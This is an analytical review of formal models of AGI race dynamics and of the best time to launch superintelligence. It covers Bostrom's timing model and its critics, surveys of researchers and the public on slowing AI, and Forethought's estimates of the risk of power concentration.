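In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

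Their model also offers some formal support for getting AGI sooner. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When the number of firms is below the critical size, the extra resources can also make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety, but above that size they make it more dangerous. Anyone using this result to defend acceleration has to show that the market is still small enough and that the extra resources won't attract new firms.

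Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the number of competitors from the intensity of competition. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab ruins them all. Gan starts with a baseline of three labs that get through takeoff in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe, then changes one factor at a time.

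| Labs and contest | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, an early arrival counts half as much | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, an early arrival counts twice as much | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One rule on research spending for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

Removing a competitor and halving the reward for speed have almost the same effect, and a rule that binds every lab does far more than either. A racing lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds but keeps all the benefit of arriving early. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger of catastrophe, added up over takeoff) before slowing down is worthwhile. The required reduction is 8.3 percentage points for each of three racing labs but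 only 0.25 for labs under a common rule, because none of them loses its place in the race when they all slow down together.

The percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the starting risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the contest so that three labs spend half their computing power on capability research. With a starting risk of 25%, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

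#### What one careful developer can achieve

The concentration argument depends on cautious leaders setting the pace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find some support for this, because a firm's competitors should slow down too if it can convincingly commit to caution. Gan finds a much weaker effect. When one of three labs nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement from putting every lab under the same rule.

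In Gan's model, a lab that slows down slightly can cause its rivals to speed up. Its slowdown makes the rivals more likely to win. If their payoff depends almost entirely on winning, they then have less to gain from more speed and more to lose in a catastrophe, so they slow down too. They speed up if they would also do well without winning.

With n labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times what each lab keeps anyway. For two labs this multiple is zero, so any prize is enough. For three labs the prize must be worth more than 3 times what each keeps, and for five labs more than 15 times. This is a fairly good argument for having few developers, since restraint spreads more easily among them.

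In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when a leading firm can slow down without losing too much. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety improves at a constant rate that neither firm controls, and a catastrophe can happen only while the more capable firm's progress is ahead of safety. The leader can stop until its rival catches up, and both firms can then choose to advance no faster than safety does.

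This kind of pacing cannot last if the danger is low, because racing is too profitable. If the danger is high, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't. In between, both are stable, and a firm that expects its rival to race is better off racing too. In one example, a leader that expects its rival to race earns only about 1.5% more by racing than by slowing down until the rival catches up, so the two firms could be stuck in a dangerous race for very little extra profit.

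Pacing also has to begin before capability gets too far ahead of safety, because the leader in the model never stops if the gap is already large. Extra years before AGI would help if safety researchers used them to close the gap, and faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. But the model includes only two firms, so it can't be used to test whether new entrants would undo the benefit.

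Here, knowing about a rival's progress helps, the opposite of the 2013 result. If firms can hide their best models for a while, one that breaks a pacing arrangement can build a larger lead before the other notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing may then survive only if they can hide them only briefly. Not knowing a rival's progress can do harm even when there is no pacing arrangement. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier work in which a developer that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability, and one that learns it is far behind gives up the race.

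#### When racing is no longer the best reply

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often call it, only if the risk of catastrophe is low enough. In that kind of race, each side does better by building whether or not the other does. Let W be the benefit of winning with an aligned AI, D the harm of a catastrophe and p the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If the other side pauses, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD, and pausing too is worth zero. Pausing is therefore better when p is greater than W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing is better at any risk above 10%.

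Each developer still wants to build if it expects others to. Developers need assurance that everyone else has really stopped, which would be easier to get if there were fewer of them. But they also have to believe in the danger. Ten developers who all put the risk at 30% may find it easier to stop than two who put it at 1%.

Sharing research could remove the reason to race. Gan shows that if all labs published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule, however many labs there were. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and what they do publish also helps foreign rivals. Publication would also make it easier for new developers to enter, so a policy that eases the race between existing developers could increase the total number of developers.

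Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition sometimes leads firms to deploy AI too early to gain an advantage, but sometimes leads them to hold back to learn from a rival's experience. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition among the businesses that build on an AI model generally leads to more investment in safety. These businesses are customers of the model's developer, so the result provides little evidence about a race between frontier developers.

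### Adding the date by hand

None of these models includes calendar dates. *To regulate or not* (2019) comes closest, with a race that lasts a set number of development rounds, which unsafe developers complete faster. But a race of 100 rounds could begin in 2026 or 2040. The number of teams is also fixed in Armstrong and colleagues' model and in Gan's, so neither can show rapid progress attracting new competitors. An argument that later AI is more dangerous because more teams will be competing must therefore take the increase in teams from outside these models.

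Years of successful safety research should also increase µ, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. In the worked case with no knowledge and full enmity, waiting until there are five teams instead of two raises the risk from 25% to 70% if µ stays the same. If µ doubles during the wait, the risk is 40%, and if it grows 2.5-fold, to 3.75, the risk is 25% again.

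Safety research might have to achieve somewhat more than that, because developers may respond to it by going faster. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, the racing labs speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

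## Mathematical models of the best launch date

Models of AI races mostly do not include calendar time. Another group of models has no race, only a single decision-maker who can launch AGI at any time. The problem in these models is to find when that person should launch it.

Safety research reduces the risk from the launch itself (the transition risk) every year, but waiting carries its own risk (the state risk). The best launch date depends on how fast the transition risk falls and how large the state risk is.

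People can disagree about the size of the state risk because they count different things. If only humanity's survival matters, the state risk consists of dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If the concern is for the people alive now, it also includes cancer and old age, which will eventually kill nearly all of them.

### Counting only humanity's survival

Binder published a very simple model of this choice in 2021, and Bostrom (2026) cites it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as one of the forerunners of his own model. Let S be the chance that humanity is still around at a given time if nobody has launched AGI, and let a be the chance that a launch at that time would go well. Humanity survives only if both happen, which has probability S × a. The background hazard h is the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than the launch.

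Each year of waiting shrinks S by the fraction h. Safety research meanwhile raises a, and if a grows by a′ per year, it grows by the fraction a′/a. As long as a′/a is greater than h, the product S × a keeps rising and it is better to wait. Once a′/a is smaller than h, the product falls. The best time to launch is therefore when

a′/a = h

or, in words, when the proportional gain in safety equals the background hazard.

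"Safety" here means the chance of success. If a year of research cuts a 99% launch risk by a tenth, the chance of success rises from 1% to about 11%, so waiting is obviously right. If it cuts a 2% risk by a tenth, the chance of success rises only from 98% to 98.2%, and a background hazard of slightly more than 0.2% a year is enough to make launching the better choice. The condition also means that humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the AI still is, unless the background hazard falls towards zero. The chance of success can't keep growing forever, and a constant hazard would eventually destroy humanity.

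If the launch risk p falls at a constant proportional rate k, the chance of success, 1 − p, grows by kp per year. Setting kp/(1 − p) equal to h gives p = h/(h + k), and the decision-maker should launch as soon as the risk falls to this level.

### Counting the people alive now

Bostrom asks the same question on a person-affecting view. He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He supposes that medicine could, with superintelligence, hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

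If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. The limit depends heavily on how many years superintelligence adds. If it adds only 20 and life is no better, the limit is 33%.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because the world is already unsafe without superintelligence, with about 170,000 people dying every day.

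Since nobody actually has to choose between now and never, he then lets the decision-maker wait. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400). At a launch risk of p, a further year of waiting raises the chance of surviving the launch by kp, and surviving it is worth 1/m1 years of life. People also get to live through the extra year. Against this, each of them has a chance m0 of dying before the launch and so losing a 1 − p chance of those 1/m1 years. The gains and the loss are equal when

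kp/m1 + 1 = m0(1 − p)/m1

and solving for p gives (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k), which is the threshold implied by the formula in the paper's Appendix A. If m1 were zero, this would be the earlier threshold for humanity's survival, with ordinary death in the place of extinction.

### One example with two answers

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two, while the background hazard of extinction is 0.1% a year. In Bostrom's appendix, a yearly fall of 10% becomes a continuous rate of k = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

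For existing people's lifespans, the threshold is (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105), or about 18.6%, and the risk falls to that level after about eight months. For humanity's survival, the threshold is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105), or about 0.94%, and the risk takes 29 years to fall that far.

| Time of launch | Launch risk | Expected remaining life of people alive now | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
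| At once | 20% | 1,120 years | 80% |
| After 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 years | 81% |
| After 10 years | 7% | 1,023 years | 92% |
| After 29 years | 0.94% | 692 years | 96% |

The two decision-makers in this example agree on every fact but want to preserve different things, and that difference alone moves the best launch date by 28 years. At the start, a year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by about 2.6% in relative terms. That is only slightly more than the 2.5% of people who die each year in the model, but it is 26 times the annual risk of extinction.

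The eight months shouldn't be taken too literally, because the starting risk is close to the threshold. With a continuous rate of 0.10 instead of 0.105, the wait is three and a half months (or about 30 years if the goal is humanity's survival). Getting the date exactly right also matters little to existing people, who lose less than a year out of more than a thousand by launching at once.

Even a modest concern for later generations changes the best launch date a lot. One forum reader modified Bostrom's model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might live later. In the illustration, they could wait almost eleven years, by which time the launch risk is 6.4%.

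Different factual assumptions could also close the gap. An eight-month wait would be best for humanity's survival only if the background hazard were about 2.4% a year, which would give humanity about a 9% chance of lasting another century without superintelligence. At a hazard of 1% a year, the best wait is about eight years.

The person-affecting answer also depends partly on a simplification. The model assumes a constant 2.5% annual risk of death, which gives people an average of 40 more years but implies about 205 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. Most people's risk of death is low now and rises later, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With 0.76% in the formula, the threshold drops to about 6%, and the wait grows from eight months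 to about eleven years. (The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.) Existing people would still want to launch much earlier than someone who counted only humanity's survival, but not nearly as soon as Bostrom's figures suggest.

### What lengthens and shortens the wait

Bostrom's formula gives these waits for other starting risks and other rates of safety progress, if only existing people's lifespans count:

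| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4, which looks like a slip, because the neighbouring entry for an 80% risk is also 14.3.)

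Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow, because fast progress would soon finish the safety work, and if progress is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement. With no progress at all, launching at once would be best for existing people even at a 95% risk, since a 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives them an expected 70 years of life, compared with 40 otherwise.

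Several forum readers complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary and that a million would have served as well. The choice makes surprisingly little difference to the timing. If people never died after the launch, the threshold in the illustration would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Once the expected life is very long, the best date depends on the chance of getting it, because a longer life multiplies the value of launching now and launching later by the same factor.

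Preferences about time and risk matter more. The decision-maker may discount the future, valuing a year of life less the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the distant centuries lose most of their value while the risk of dying soon keeps nearly all of its weight, so the wait in the illustration grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait disappears, because an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner. If the improvement is large enough, discounting makes the best launch date earlier rather than later.

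Bostrom next accounts for the fact that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He uses a standard formula in which each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, and takes the rate of decline from health economics research. The best choice is then once again to wait, this time for 1.1 years, when the launch risk is still 17.9%.

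### Why the model favours speed first and a pause later

In the modeling so far, safety research progresses steadily and AGI is available from the start. Bostrom's next model drops both assumptions and has two phases. Phase 1 is the time until AGI first exists, and Phase 2 is any deliberate delay between then and large-scale deployment.

Bostrom shares the view that safety research achieves more once researchers have the system itself, which they can test in confinement and also put to work on the research. He therefore expects a burst of progress at the start of Phase 2, followed by diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier problems. In his scenarios, the launch risk falls at the following rates:

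| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Just after | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Afterwards | Unlimited | 2% |

The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years after AGI. Research before AGI reduces the risk by 5% a year, so it takes more than twelve years to achieve the same reduction. A fixed amount of time for making AI safer is therefore best spent just after AGI exists.

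One of Bostrom's scenarios assumes that AGI is five years away by default, early safety progress is 5% a year and a launch today would carry a 20% risk. If nobody can speed up AGI, the best pause lasts about nine months, and the launch comes after 5.8 years at a risk of 9.4%. If the decision-maker can speed it up without limit, the best plan is to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People then get the benefits four and a half years sooner, at a risk of about 10.5%, roughly one percentage point higher.

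The speed depends more on his ethical assumptions than the pause does. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival and assumed a background hazard of 0.1% a year would prefer the slower of these two plans, which gives humanity a 90.1% chance of survival, compared with 89.4% for the faster one. They would also want a pause after AGI, but a much longer one. On the person-affecting view, the faster plan remains better even at the true death rate of 0.76%.

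High starting risk also weakens the case for speed. If the risk in the same scenario is 80%, the decision-maker should use all five years and then pause for another 2.2. But if AGI is twenty years away by default, an earlier launch is better in Bostrom's calculation at every starting risk he tries, including 99%. For existing people, the slow progress made by waiting isn't worth such a long delay.

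These results depend on the assumed burst of progress after AGI, for which the paper gives reasons but no measurements. They also assume that hurrying does no harm except to reduce research time, and that the decision-maker can still pause at the end. In the example, a developer that rushes to AGI and then cannot pause has to launch at a 20% risk instead of 10.5%. Competition could easily prevent a pause, particularly if the rush attracted more competitors or made existing ones more aggressive. Bostrom recognises that nobody fully controls the timing. He thinks the length of Phase 1 depends mainly on technical difficulty and competitive investment, which are hard to change, while company leaders or policymakers may have more control over the pause.

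In another version of the model, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is when AGI arrives. The initial risk is equally likely to have any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with risk r fails with probability r. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Such tests are crude and can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

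The risk of death could also change around the time AGI arrives. If it doubles, perhaps because almost-general AI has helped people make biological weapons, the nine-month pause in the five-year scenario shrinks to under four months. Better medicine has the opposite effect. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might be sensible to wait 50 years for AGI, because most people alive today could still expect to live to see it.

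### Who bears the risk

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the illustration, a person with ten years left to live would accept an immediate launch at any risk up to about 48%, while a person with 60 years left would wait four years, until the risk was 13%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best date earlier. The reverse would hold if years beyond about seventy added little to a life, but he argues that long lives seem less desirable today mainly because of the bad health and loneliness common in old age.

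One forum reader objected that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people for the benefit of the rest. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of people who die, so the 97% limit applies equally to both cases. Most people would find the second monstrous, but the first is arguably worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

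Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant only to show when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He built the later models to add some of what it leaves out. He also thought that killing part of the population by lottery might differ morally from allowing a technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same. His reply about the 97% is fair, but the later models can also favor launching despite substantial risks of killing everyone, and they too count only the years that existing people can expect to live.

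Another reader doubted that everybody would get the longer life. If only one person in ten lived to 1,400 and the others still had 40 years, life expectancy would average 176 years, and launching would raise the average at any risk of death below 77%. Nine people in ten would then face up to a 77% risk of death for no gain, which the average does not show. The models also leave out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Several readers thought such an outcome quite possible.

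Readers also objected to how Bostrom treats alternatives to superintelligence. He works out how life-extending medicine would change the best date but never estimates how likely it is to come without superintelligence. One reader pointed out that the main results in effect give it no chance. Others asked why he ignored the preservation of bodies or brains after death. He replied that progress on either would be a good way to make a longer wait best for existing people, but that longevity research had been slow so far and almost nobody signs up for preservation. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medicine, which would be another reason to schedule any pause as late as possible.

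### Whether the calculation should guide anyone

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls Bostrom one of the greatest influences on his thinking about AI and says the paper shocked him. Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but this paper omits them. Haggstrom calls the sentence announcing the omission "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown any reckless policy as the mere output of a calculation. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom must still answer for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the impersonal one.

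Haggstrom also objects that the models measure well-being and leave out most of what people want. He expects that the average person, if asked whether to accept a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life, would think the question mad. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The paper does not mention consent, and he dreads policymakers reading it.

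Forum readers had similar fears about how people would use the paper. One expected people to quote the surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" as general support for acceleration, then fall back on the narrow calculation when challenged. The abstract mentions the person-affecting stance, but critics thought most readers would miss how much the paper's conclusions depend on it.

Bostrom agreed that the stance might not be correct and said he would not endorse it as a complete view. He defended it as one part of a more plausible ethics, and said philosophers can work out the implications of each part separately. His earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, and one showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if all possible future people count equally.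 His critics replied that existing people do care what becomes of humanity, even if they don't care equally about everyone who might ever live, and that a model of existing people's interests should include this concern. Bostrom's paper covers affection for relatives and friends, which he expects to roughly cancel out between young and old, but it has no term for caring about later generations.

He opens *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum with a warning not to fixate on the specific numbers. He also explains there that he had planned an impersonal analysis as well but set it aside for length, and that it "might never get done". The paper states that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. They treat the launch date as something that someone can set directly, whereas real attempts to change it have other effects.

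### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom illustrates those other effects by listing fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI.

A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. A pause meant to be short may become a permanent ban, or governments may keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. A pause would also expose the world for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced. And if hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, the resulting overhang could make AI progress explosive afterwards.

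Rules and their enforcement could cause other problems. Badly designed regulation could add paperwork and slow down useful products without reducing the danger. Development could move underground, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would push development into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work. Parties to an international agreement might cheat or come into conflict over accusations of cheating, and a government apparatus strong enough to prevent this could move the world towards totalitarianism.

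A pause could also cause a recession, after which people might fight harder over what was left. The remaining dangers come largely from campaigning. If the warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them. Calls for a pause can draw attention to AI's strategic value and so intensify international competition. Some campaigners may become violent, and the issue may become too polarised for sensible policy. AI companies may also become defensive and sideline safety researchers.

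The list contains no probabilities, so it can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some of the dangers also depend on opposite conditions. A pause with weak enforcement drives development elsewhere, while strict enforcement threatens freedom and makes a permanent ban more likely. One forum reader thought most of the items were straw men, and that a pause might have been too early in 2023 but would hardly be too early in 2026. Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign could do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

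Bostrom expects the dangers to vary with the kind of pause. A government moratorium brings more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation, and it is more likely to last too long if it grows out of a political movement against AI. A worldwide ban with inspections could prevent secret military projects, but it would be the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. He is more favourable to a leading developer using up its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He notes that nobody clearly leads at present and that any lead is only a few months. In his scenarios, safety progress is fastest in the first three and a half months after AGI, so a lead of that size might cover this period but probably not the following year, when progress is slower.

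## Surveys and expert estimates

Bostrom's timing model takes a starting risk and a rate of safety progress as inputs, and nobody can measure either. The best available substitute is the judgment of people who know about AI, and a few surveys have collected their views on the pace of progress.

### What AI researchers prefer

In October 2023, AI Impacts and its academic collaborators surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was which speed of worldwide AI progress over the following five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

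AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About 10% of the researchers invited replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article.

| Preferred pace | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | 25% |
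| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 39% | 34% |

(The published shares do not add up to exactly 100% in either year.)

Researchers were almost evenly divided both times. Support for faster progress fell by five percentage points. The total share who wanted slower progress hardly changed, but more of them wanted it much slower.

The instruction about all projects is useful because it removes the worry that a slowdown would let a careless rival get ahead. The answers therefore reflect views about pace itself more closely than most public arguments do. But they are little help in deciding whether to slow down alone, which is often the choice a company or government has.

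"Optimistic for humanity's future" covers much more than safety. A researcher might think faster progress makes a catastrophe somewhat more likely and still prefer it for the sake of new medicines. The wording also doesn't make clear whether the question is about prediction or action. Someone could feel more optimistic on learning that AI progress was slow without thinking a deliberate slowdown would help.

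Most of the researchers surveyed probably weren't thinking about a choice between AGI in two years and AGI in twenty. The combined forecast in 2023 was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In 2024, the date for a 50% chance was 2042. The median respondent in 2023 saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching that milestone. OpenAI's case for an early start depends on avoiding a fast takeoff, and most of these researchers did not expect one.

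People who fear an AI catastrophe do not necessarily want to slow AI down. In 2024, 51% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, but only 34% wanted slower progress. This implies that at least roughly a third of the worried respondents did not want slower progress, though the estimate is approximate because AI Impacts puts many of its questions to only some respondents. They may have thought that the benefits justified the risk, or that slowing down wouldn't reduce it. A larger share of respondents, 72%, wanted society to prioritise safety research more.

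Small differences in these surveys deserve little weight because rewording a question can move the answer by decades. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each probability put human-level machines 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each year put them 34 years away. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. A differently worded question about pace could easily have produced a majority for one side. Grace and colleagues also point out that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical forces that shape AI.

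The 2024 sample probably includes too few employees of frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. These employees know the newest systems best but also have the most to gain from faster AI development, so it is hard to guess which way their underrepresentation shifts the result.

More recent evidence is thin. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points, so this is not evidence of a change from the 34% in 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey, perhaps the same one, wanted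 frontier development slowed or stopped. Nearly half of Cybernews's respondents thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within two years, so those respondents were answering about something they considered close.

### What the public prefers

The public seems keener on a pause than researchers are. In September 2026, the polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France for Politico. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 45% and 51% in each country agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause. Between 31% and 40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue because of the benefits they expected.

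Someone might choose the pause because they fear extinction, or because they like today's AI and see no need for more. Between 55% and 65% of people in each country thought there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and on average 12% thought it almost certain. But the pollsters did not ask whether people would still want a pause if it let unused computing power build up or meant that more developers would be racing when it ended. These two effects are the main arguments for short timelines, and few people outside the field have heard of them.

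American voters' views on a pause depend on foreign competition. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% supported a pause and 40% opposed one, which is close to a tie given the subgroup's larger margin of error. Yet nearly half of them also thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. A voter who wants a pause only if other countries are bound by it too could hold both views.

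Going by these polls, a government that wanted to negotiate a pause would find substantial public support for it, at least in these six countries. But that support isn't evidence of whether a pause would make anyone safer.

### Forethought's three dates

Researchers fear other outcomes besides AI takeover. In 2024, about 70% thought that authoritarian governments using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and concentration of power was among the concerns the researchers raised most often.

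Forethought compared three dates by which AI research might be fully automated, and tried to include such dangers in its estimates for futures without takeover.

If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very probably do it. The takeoff would be fast and come mostly from better software. Governments would have adopted little AI by then, there would be no binding international agreement, and the United States would have made no major public investment in AI safety. Safety organisations would have plenty of money from investments in AI companies, but no time to spend most of it.

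If it happens by the end of 2035, the developer will probably still be American, though it may be a newer company or a government project, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. People will have had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. They may have better tools for reasoning and research, but they may also face more propaganda and a higher risk of biological weapons.

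By the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. AI has by then been part of ordinary economic life for years, takeoff is probably slower, and people may be able to use large amounts of roughly human-level AI labour for safety work during takeoff.

Forethought measured the value of each future by the chance that it turns out close to the best possible. Two of its researchers, Mia and Will, estimated four probabilities for each date and multiplied them together. Each estimate was conditional on there being no takeover and on everything higher in the table having gone well.

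| | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Their values develop well and they can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
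| **Product as published** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| **Product recomputed** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. "Good enough" values are those that would lead to the best values after careful reflection. Will's totals are much lower than Mia's, mostly because he gives some weight to the possibility that very few people have good enough values, perhaps only those who already sympathise with something like utilitarianism.

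Mia's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14, so her estimates make 2035 75% better than 2045, rather than the 93% Forethought reports. This correction doesn't change the order of the three dates. Both Mia and Will rank 2035 first, then 2027, then 2045, although Will's figures for 2027 and 2045 are nearly equal.

### Why the middle date comes first

The drawback of the early date is the danger of a coup in the United States, and the drawback of the late date is China's growing influence. Mia gives enough detail to calculate how much each danger contributes to the risk of extreme concentration of power.

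| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States gains a decisive strategic advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Extreme concentration if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| China gains a decisive strategic advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Extreme concentration if it does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Risk through the United States | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Risk through China | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| **Total risk** | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

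With a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world, an American coup becomes much less likely. By 2045 this gain is smaller than the added risk from China. (The total for 2045 implies a 72.5% chance of avoiding extreme concentration, a little below the 75% that Mia used.)

Will thinks a decisive strategic advantage becomes less likely over time, and puts the chance that some country gains one at 90%, 75% and 60% for the three dates. He puts the chance that the United States wins the race to AGI at 95%, 80% and 50%. If China and the United States would be equally likely to gain such an advantage after winning, China's chance of gaining one is about 5%, 15% and 30%, well below Mia's figures. He agrees with her that extreme concentration would follow about half the time if China won, compared with 10% to 20% of the time if the United States did.

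The comparison depends heavily on that 50%, and neither estimator cites evidence for it. If it were 25%, Mia's total risk would be about 21% in 2027 and 15% in 2045, so the later date would be safer from extreme concentration.

Other catastrophes, mainly war and engineered pandemics, make little difference. Extra years allow both more preparation and more opportunities for disaster. A very fast takeoff might prevent a war if one country gained a decisive advantage before its rival noticed there was anything to fight over, while a slow one leaves time for treaties. Between 2027 and 2045, the chance of avoiding such catastrophes falls by two percentage points in Mia's estimate and three in Will's. That is a net loss of between 0.1 and 0.2 points a year over 18 years, about the same as the background hazard in the earlier illustration of Bostrom's model.

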